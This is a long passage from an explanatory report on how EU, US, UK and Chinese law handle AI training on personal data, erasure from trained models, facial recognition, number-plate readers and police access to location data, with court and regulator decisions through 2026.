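Suppose she asks an AI company to erase her diabetes forum posts, which it scraped and used for training. She has to show that the posts are hers, so she must reveal her pseudonym to a company that may not have known who she was. If the company relies on legitimate interest, she also has to object and give reasons based on her own situation. The company must then stop using the posts unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. The table shows what the company can do if it accepts her request.

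| Where the posts are | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Its saved copy of the forum | Delete the posts | Replies that quote her |
| Training data for its next model | Leave the posts out | Copies on other websites |
| The trained model | Retrain without the posts, or try unlearning | Memorised text, unless it retrains |
| The model's answers | Block her name or other details | Answers that describe her without naming her |
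| Models that others have downloaded | Release a new version | The old version |

A company cannot reliably remove Marta's details from a trained model, because retraining costs too much and unlearning may leave the text recoverable. It is therefore likely to filter the model's answers instead, which requires keeping some of the details she wanted deleted.

In April 2024, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else ChatGPT said about that person.

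### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If a trained model is anonymous, a company can delete its saved copy of a person's posts and keep the model trained on them unchanged. Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in July 2024 that language models in general are anonymous because they store numerical relationships between fragments of words rather than records about people.

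The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, disagreed that December. It concluded in its opinion on AI models that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators have to judge each one separately (EDPB, 2024). According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data from the model itself and the likelihood that somebody could obtain such data by asking it questions are both insignificant. Some models can never be anonymous, and Privacy-Web's *Hoe verhoudt de AVG zich tot AI-toepassingen* mentions the opinion's example of a model that imitates a particular person's voice.

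Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators should consider how likely it is that personal data could be extracted from a model, and whether anyone could use the model to single out a person or link records about them. Regulators should also look at how the developer selected its data and whether it tested the model against known attacks. A developer that kept no records of such tests would struggle to defend a claim that its model is anonymous.

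The EDPB did not say what probability counts as insignificant. The models trained on Enron's emails would surely fail, because they often reproduced the most common addresses in their training data. It is less clear whether a model that rarely reproduced an address would pass. Differential privacy would give a developer the strongest case that a model passes.

The opinion also explains how to test a claim of legitimate interest. The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and no less intrusive way to pursue it. It must then weigh that interest against people's rights and consider whether they could reasonably have expected this use of their data. Using data from a diabetes forum is harder to justify than using data from a newspaper's website. Developers can strengthen their case by skipping sensitive sites or by letting people opt out before training starts.

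A regulator can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to delete the data or, in a serious case, the model itself. But the European Data Protection Board accepts that the earlier breach does not make later use of the model unlawful if the finished model really is anonymous, which gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity.

### Decisions since the opinion

Courts and regulators have treated AI training inconsistently. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training, partly because anyone could already see the posts and users could object beforehand. The ruling was provisional and does not bind courts in other countries.

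Italy's regulator has been stricter. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data before identifying a legal ground, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In 2025 the regulator fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, again partly over the legal ground.

A copyright case may matter more to someone in Marta's position. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of several German songs, because ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple requests. The same reasoning could support a finding that a model contains someone's address. But that person would first have to get the model to produce the address, which is much harder than getting it to produce the lyrics of a famous song.

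None of these decisions made a company delete a language model.

### Fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI lets investigators search billions of face photographs copied from the web. Four EU regulators have fined it, but the GDPR is hard to enforce against a company with no office in Europe.

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
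| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Italian, French and Dutch regulators found that Clearview had no legal ground for collecting the photographs, used biometric data unlawfully and did not respect people's rights to see and erase their data. The Italian regulator also ordered the company to erase its data on people in Italy.

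The fines total about €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. That argument is weak, since the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. Clearview also called the Dutch fine unenforceable, which may be right in practice because American courts traditionally refuse to collect penalties for other governments.

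In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, asking prosecutors to investigate Clearview and its managers. Some deliberate breaches of data protection are crimes under Austrian law, so prosecutors could pursue the managers personally. A convicted manager could go to prison, especially if they travelled to Europe.

Regulators have more power over Clearview's customers than over Clearview itself. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service unlawfully. Such fines can keep Clearview out of the European market, but they do not remove Europeans' photos from its database.

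### Surveillance that the AI Act bans

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned the scraping method that Clearview used, along with several other practices. The table is based on the Act itself and on a summary by the European Commission, which proposes EU laws.

| Banned practice | What the ban does not cover |
|---|---|
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the web or CCTV | Collecting pictures of specific people; scraping voices; training image generators |
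| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, such as checking whether a pilot is tired; software that analyses only text |
| Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Inferring the same things from text |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Supporting a human assessment based on facts that link the person to a crime |
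| Live identification of people in public places by police | Three exceptions that a country can adopt by law |

The AI Act's bans leave out much of what language models can do. Software that rates the mood of workplace chats falls outside the ban on emotion recognition because it analyses text rather than faces or voices. A program that infers a person's religion from their posts would also fall outside the bans, though the GDPR would still apply.

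The face-scraping ban has no exception for police, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban does not seem to stop them from using databases built before it. In its guidelines, the Commission rejects the argument that people who post a photograph have consented to being in a face database.

Police may identify people in real time only if their country has passed a law that permits it. They may do so only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another threat to people's lives, or to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime.

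A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but must delete everything if the request is refused. These exceptions would be hard to apply to a deployment like those in London, where cameras scan a street for more than 15,000 people wanted for many different reasons.

The police ban does not apply to shops that compare customers' faces with a list of suspected thieves, but the GDPR does. It generally forbids identifying people by their faces without explicit consent or a specific legal basis. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security, so it would not restrict an intelligence agency's own tools.

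A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. In early 2026, however, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action.

Divided responsibility for enforcement may be one reason. Under a bill that Ireland published in February 2026, the central bank would enforce the bans in finance, an employment body would do so in the workplace, and the media and data protection regulators would share some of the rest. Some companies may also have withdrawn banned products before regulators could fine them.

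### Postponed rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act allows other sensitive uses but classes them as *high-risk*. These include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers, prices health insurance or identifies people by their faces. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system, and people will be able to demand an explanation of some decisions.

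Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Parliament approved a delay in June, as announced in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the delay became law in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

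The delay also affects police who search recorded footage for a face. They will need approval to search for a known suspect, but not for a first attempt to identify one from evidence linked to the crime. Many wrongful arrests began with such a first attempt. A more useful rule will bar police from taking action that has adverse legal consequences for someone based on a match alone. It might have helped Angela Lipps, the American grandmother jailed over a false match.

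### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The delay was part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Supporters expect the whole package to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The changes to the GDPR are not yet law, but the member states agreed on their version on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

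The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that a record might not count as personal for an organisation that could not identify the person in it. The member states kept the existing definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data protection authorities had also opposed the change. One of them, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

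Part of the Commission's idea remains in a new article on pseudonymised data (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). If a company replaces names with codes and passes the records on, the records would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But language models have made identification much easier, so a buyer of pseudonymised chats may be able to identify people it could not have identified a few years ago. The EDPB would have to explain how the rule works in practice.

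The most disputed change is Article 88bis, which would state that companies can develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest. The member states rejected such an article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EU's data protection authorities had supported the idea in February, provided it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

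Cornelißen describes the safeguards in the October text. A company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, as legitimate interest requires. People could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever the legal ground. Training data could include sensitive data, such as health details, only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) notes that the member states had strengthened the safeguards on sensitive data.

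Once Marta's posts about her diabetes were in a trained model, this would in effect make a filter an acceptable substitute for erasing them. Companies already do something close to this, but she would gain a clear right to the filter.

Supporters of the article want legal certainty. In September, business groups, mainly from central and eastern Europe, wrote to the member states, whose draft then recognised legitimate interest as a ground for AI only in its non-binding introduction. In *Getting the Digital Omnibus right*, Snażyk, Jabůrková and colleagues (2026) argued that small developers face long, costly and uncertain legal assessments, and that each country might interpret the law differently. They also objected to the rules on sensitive data, because a company would have to search for such data to delete it.

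Critics think the article would decide in advance how to balance companies' interests against people's rights. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would generally prevail, even for data that people entered decades ago and for people who have never used an AI product. It also argues that the promised safeguards change nothing, because the GDPR already gives people a right to object. noyb expects the largest American companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data.

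Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, which refers to the existing ground and so to its balancing test. But a court might give more weight to the developer's side if the law itself stated that AI development can be a legitimate interest. The right to object is also weak, as the critics say. The Commission's proposal would have let people object without giving a reason, whereas the existing right makes them explain their situation and lets the company refuse on compelling grounds. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, which represents Europe's teaching unions, complained that a leaked September draft had dropped the unconditional right to object and an exclusion for children.

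Germany's position shows that a country could vote against the package for reasons other than privacy. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), Germany had wanted to go further and limit people's rights to information, correction and erasure against AI companies. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany then voted against the October text, along with Austria and Estonia. Cornelißen says Germany's main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets.

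The package would also change the reporting of data breaches. At present a company must tell the regulator about a breach, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the October text it would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. This would reduce paperwork for companies, but regulators would learn about fewer breaches.

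Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate a final text with the member states and the Commission. The current GDPR applies until they agree.

A separate proposal from 2022 would have forced messaging services to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. In November 2025 the member states replaced compulsory scanning with voluntary scanning in their version. They then had to negotiate a final text with Parliament.

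## Law in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of records, but no general law like the GDPR. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It would cover Marta's file at an American clinic, but not the question about diabetes that she typed into a chatbot. Other federal laws cover credit reports, bank customers' data and data that websites collect from children under 13.

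Bills for a general federal privacy law stalled in 2022 and 2024, mainly over whether it should replace stricter state laws, such as California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue. Businesses oppose individual lawsuits because they fear huge class actions. About 20 states have passed their own general privacy laws, and most leave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

### The Federal Trade Commission

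The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Collecting a lot of data may be neither deceptive nor unfair if the company discloses it, so many of the agency's privacy cases are about broken promises.

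Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. The company also used some of their photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses, and it kept the photos of users who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those users' photos, the face embeddings it had made without consent and the models it had developed with users' photos.

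Everalbum paid no fine because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first breach of this law. Losing the models may have harmed the company more than a fine would have, since it took away what the company had gained from the data. A major developer of language models would lose far more if it had to delete its models.

The unfairness test can apply to a company that made no promise. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security in its stores. The FTC had accused it of using a system that wrongly flagged thousands of customers as shoplifters or troublemakers.

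In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It is seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but does not accuse it of wrongdoing. The subpoenas are still a more serious step than the orders the FTC sent to seven chatbot companies in 2025 under its power to conduct studies with no specific law enforcement purpose.

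### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois lets individuals sue companies that mishandle their biometric data. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must tell people in writing why it is collecting their fingerprints or face measurements and how long it will keep them, and get their written permission. It may not sell the data. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. The state's highest court ruled in 2019 that they do not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself.

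Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that suggested names for faces in users' photos. People who filed a claim received nearly $400 each. In November 2021 the company said it would shut down the software and delete face data on more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit was probably only one reason.

Potential damages under the Illinois law rose sharply in 2023, when the state's highest court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint for 250 days could then claim for 500 violations, or $500,000 at the lower rate. In 2024 the legislature limited damages to one payment per person. A federal appeals court has since applied the limit to older cases, which experts expect to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

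Large claims remain possible. Apple faces a class action over the iPhone's Photos app, which groups pictures by face. In August, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) put the case's potential value at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. On 30 September, a judge largely refused to end the case but removed one of its three groups of claimants. According to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026), the judge ruled that encrypted face data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's.

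A similar case against Samsung failed because the users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). Illinois law therefore gives companies a reason to keep face data on the customer's device.

### The Clearview AI settlements

Clearview AI reached two very different settlements under the Illinois law. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to change the company's practices and did not seek damages. In the 2022 settlement of that suit, Clearview agreed to permanently stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop selling to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The settlement did not affect its contracts with federal agencies such as ICE.

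The other case was a class action seeking damages, which Clearview said it could not afford to pay. Lawyers for both sides agreed that people in the database would share a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. A judge approved the deal in 2025. It gave the victims a financial interest in Clearview selling more face searches, since that would raise the value of their stake.

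A federal appeals court threw out the Clearview AI settlement in July 2026, and the people in the database have so far received nothing from it. *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* (Law360) reports that the judges objected because nobody representing the nationwide group had agreed to the deal, which gave its members comparatively "meager" benefits. The judges also thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment, according to *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed* (Bilyk, 2026).

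### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules cover decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care that a computer system makes with little or no human involvement. A business must tell people before it uses such a system, explain on request how the system reached a decision about them, and in many cases let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if, for example, it lets people appeal to a human who can change the decision.

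The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using these systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there is no enforcement record yet. The rules exclude systems that only advise a human who actually makes the decision. A company could avoid the rules by having an employee review the system's output, but the employee must understand the output and have the authority to reject it.

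California's privacy agency and attorney general can enforce the rules, but individuals can sue under the state's general privacy law only over certain data breaches. In 2025 the attorney general reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, which had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read. Like the title of Marta's chat, these titles can reveal an illness.

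Individuals can also sue under California's separate law on number-plate readers, but a state appeals court has required them to show "actual harm". Under that reading, a driver whose movements a company has logged for years might have no case unless somebody misused the log. The ACLU of Northern California and other groups argue in a brief that mass collection is itself the harm the law was meant to prevent.

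### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

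An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state AI laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. The threat of losing money may still discourage states from passing new ones.

### When the police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant from a judge to conduct a search. Before phones recorded people's movements, courts had ruled that the amendment does not protect what anyone can see in public, or information that people voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Together, these exceptions seemed to leave location records unprotected.

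In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search when they obtained months of a man's location records from his phone company. The records showed nearly everywhere he had been, and he could hardly avoid creating them. The Court did not decide how much location data police could obtain before doing so counted as a search.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to make Google produce location data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around that time. They narrowed the list in stages until Google named three users, including the robber. Prosecutors argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search and that the robber had chosen to share it with Google. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Justice Elena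 Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court rules constitutional privacy protections apply to cellphone users' location history* (2026). The Court left a lower court to decide whether this search was lawful.

The Court compared location histories to emails and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. The same reasoning could prevent police from obtaining chatbot conversations without a warrant, but it would not stop a court from ordering a company to produce them in a civil case.

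### Searching number-plate databases

Courts disagree about number-plate readers. The leading pending case, *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, began with ten robberies and attempted robberies around Cleveland. Security cameras had filmed a black Chevrolet Camaro with a bumper sticker, but its temporary plate was unreadable. Without a warrant, an analyst searched two plate-reader systems using the car's description and found a clear picture of the plate. The car belonged to Lawrence Sturdivant. The case file contains 26 photographs of it, taken over six weeks.

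Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled in June 2025 that this was not a search, because the law requires drivers to display their plates. He added that 26 photographs, none taken at night, revealed little about Sturdivant's life. But he called the question "close and difficult" and warned that police who searched such databases without a warrant were putting their evidence at risk.

A federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached the opposite result on 1 October 2026. A sheriff's deputy had looked up Melisa Kyle's car mainly because it had a California plate. Flock's database showed him 50 sightings in several states over a month. He then searched the car and found methamphetamine. Hill threw out the evidence, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision*. The ruling does not bind other judges, and Flock says it goes against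 most court decisions on the subject.

| Case | Records | Average per day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter (2018) | Phone company's location records | 101 | Yes |
| Chatrie (2026) | Google location history | 720 | Yes |
| Sturdivant (2025) | Plate scans over six weeks | 0.6 | No, under appeal |
| Kyle (2026) | Plate scans over a month | 1.7 | Yes |

Plate readers record far fewer locations than phones do, so the number of records alone cannot explain Hill's decision. The timing matters more, because Calabrese ruled a year before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court refused to excuse a search on the ground that it was short. His argument that plates are visible still holds, but Hill answered that people carrying phones also move through places where anyone can see them. Her answer is convincing for a month of travel but less so for a single scan, which gives an officer little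 more information than standing at the roadside would. The courts have not yet decided where the line between the two falls.

On 9 November 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the ACLU filed a brief in Sturdivant's appeal, arguing that tracking drivers through a nationwide network of cameras is a search (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). A judge rejected the ACLU's challenge to a Virginia city's cameras in *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, and another appeals court is now considering the case. EFF has also asked Wisconsin's highest court to require warrants for such searches under the state's constitution (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking the Wisconsin Supreme Court to End Warrantless ALPR Searches*).

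A warrant rule would probably not have hindered the police much in Cleveland. Calabrese noted that they seemed to have enough evidence for a warrant and were in no hurry. The Oklahoma deputy had only a lane change and an out-of-state plate, which would hardly have persuaded a judge. According to Tokson (2026) in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, the rule would also obstruct officers who use the readers to stalk women, and there are numerous reported cases of this.

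Winning on this point might not help Sturdivant himself. Courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officers reasonably believed they were obeying the law, as the trial judge did in Chatrie's case.

### How agencies avoid warrants by buying data

A US government agency that buys location data may not need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not companies, and agencies argue that they may buy what any business could buy. A 1986 law generally stops phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, but it does not cover a data broker that got similar records from a weather app. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes such purchases as entirely legal. He warns that using a social media account once to log in to a delivery service can be enough to connect the account to a real name.

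*Chatrie* weakens the agencies' argument, because the Court held that people keep their privacy in data they let a company store. But the police in that case had compelled Google to produce the data, so the Court did not have to consider companies that sell data willingly. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict these purchases.

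In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the data broker Gravy Analytics from selling location data that reveals visits to places such as clinics and churches, but it made an exception for national security and law enforcement.

### The United Kingdom

No British statute specifically authorises police face recognition. Police in England and Wales rely on their general common law power to prevent and detect crime. Human rights, equality and data protection laws limit that power. Data protection law, for example, allows police to process face data only if the person consents or the processing is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement.

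The main UK ruling on police facial recognition concerns Ed Bridges, a campaigner whom South Wales Police probably scanned twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully because its rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and because it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. The court did not ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it after rewriting its rules.

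In January 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's rules on facial recognition. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom officers stopped after a false match. The force was still using the cameras that October.

In 2012 the High Court held that the Metropolitan Police could not keep custody photographs of unconvicted people indefinitely. The government responded by letting people ask for deletion, but police still hold many of the photographs because nobody has asked. They had kept one of Alvi Choudhury, which led to his second wrongful arrest.

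The Home Office is expanding the technology before its promised statute and oversight body are in place. In January 2026 it announced that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50. Until Parliament passes a new law, each police force largely decides for itself how serious a crime must be to justify a search.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law against companies as well as the police. In 2024 it ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure and related organisations to stop using the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 workers to record their attendance. It fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the next year, ruling that the ICO had no power over a company serving foreign police. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back.

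British people can sue over misuse of their data, but rarely as a group. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because each of them would have had to prove damage. Illinois law allows people to claim a fixed sum without proving damage when the case involves their faces.

### China

China's rules for businesses are in some ways stricter than American ones. Since 1 June 2025, measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security have required anyone using face recognition to have a specific purpose and a real need for it. A business that relies on consent must ask for it separately from its other terms, and needs a parent's consent for children under 14. Businesses must normally keep face data on the device that collected it, and must register with the authorities once they hold data on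 100,000 people.

A business also may not make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work just as well. A hotel would have to let Marta check in with her passport. The measures ban face recognition equipment inside hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. They do not apply to developing face recognition or training its algorithms, so they would not stop a Chinese company from building a dataset like CommonPool, although the general privacy law would still apply.

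Organisations may install the equipment in public places if it is necessary for public security and they put up signs. The measures do not define public security, and the police ministry that helped write them also runs much of the country's camera surveillance. China's privacy law formally covers state bodies, but they do not have to inform people when doing so would obstruct official duties. No independent court or regulator can limit the police as the Supreme Court did in *Chatrie*.

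The two authorities can investigate businesses, and fines under the privacy law can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of annual turnover. There is no reliable public count of penalties under the 2025 measures. Individuals can also sue. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou after it replaced fingerprint entry with face scans. By 2021 he had won 1,038 yuan (about $160) and the deletion of his data.

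### Lawsuits, regulators and bans compared

Private lawsuits have led to large payments and changed some companies' practices, but public enforcers have won the largest sums. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier privacy settlement with the FTC, and its parent company, Meta, agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition. Everalbum provides a rare example of how a company responds to the two kinds of threat. In 2018 it began asking permission for face recognition from users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU, all of which had laws on biometric data. It did not ask other users until 2019. Only Illinois and the EU allowed individuals to sue, so the risk of a regulator's lawsuit may have been enough to prompt the change in Texas and Washington.

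Lawsuits are a poor way to compensate people, though. A federal appeals court recently approved a $62 million settlement over Google's use of location data. The money goes to lawyers and outside organisations, and the affected users get nothing (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*). The judges accepted that paying everyone directly was "infeasible". People also have to find out what happened before they can sue, which is much easier with a fingerprint clock at work than with a secret risk score.

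A regulator can demand documents that customers never see, and can order a company to delete a model. But its power depends on whether it can enforce its orders against the company. Clearview accepted limits on its American business in the ACLU case, while there is no public sign that it has paid any of its European fines. The difference probably has more to do with where Clearview is based than with who brought the case. Regulators also choose which cases to pursue, and an agency whose leaders change with the government may lose interest.

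A ban is easier to understand and doesn't require people to prove harm, but somebody still has to enforce it. No authority had announced any action under the EU's bans by early 2026. San Francisco and Austin both barred their police from using face recognition, but The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked other forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had done this at least five times, without getting a match, and Austin's at least 13 times. Some police forces run thousands of searches, so the bans probably did reduce use. TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional* reports that members of Congress have proposed a national ban on number-plate readers, which would prevent police from avoiding a local ban by asking another American force to search for them.
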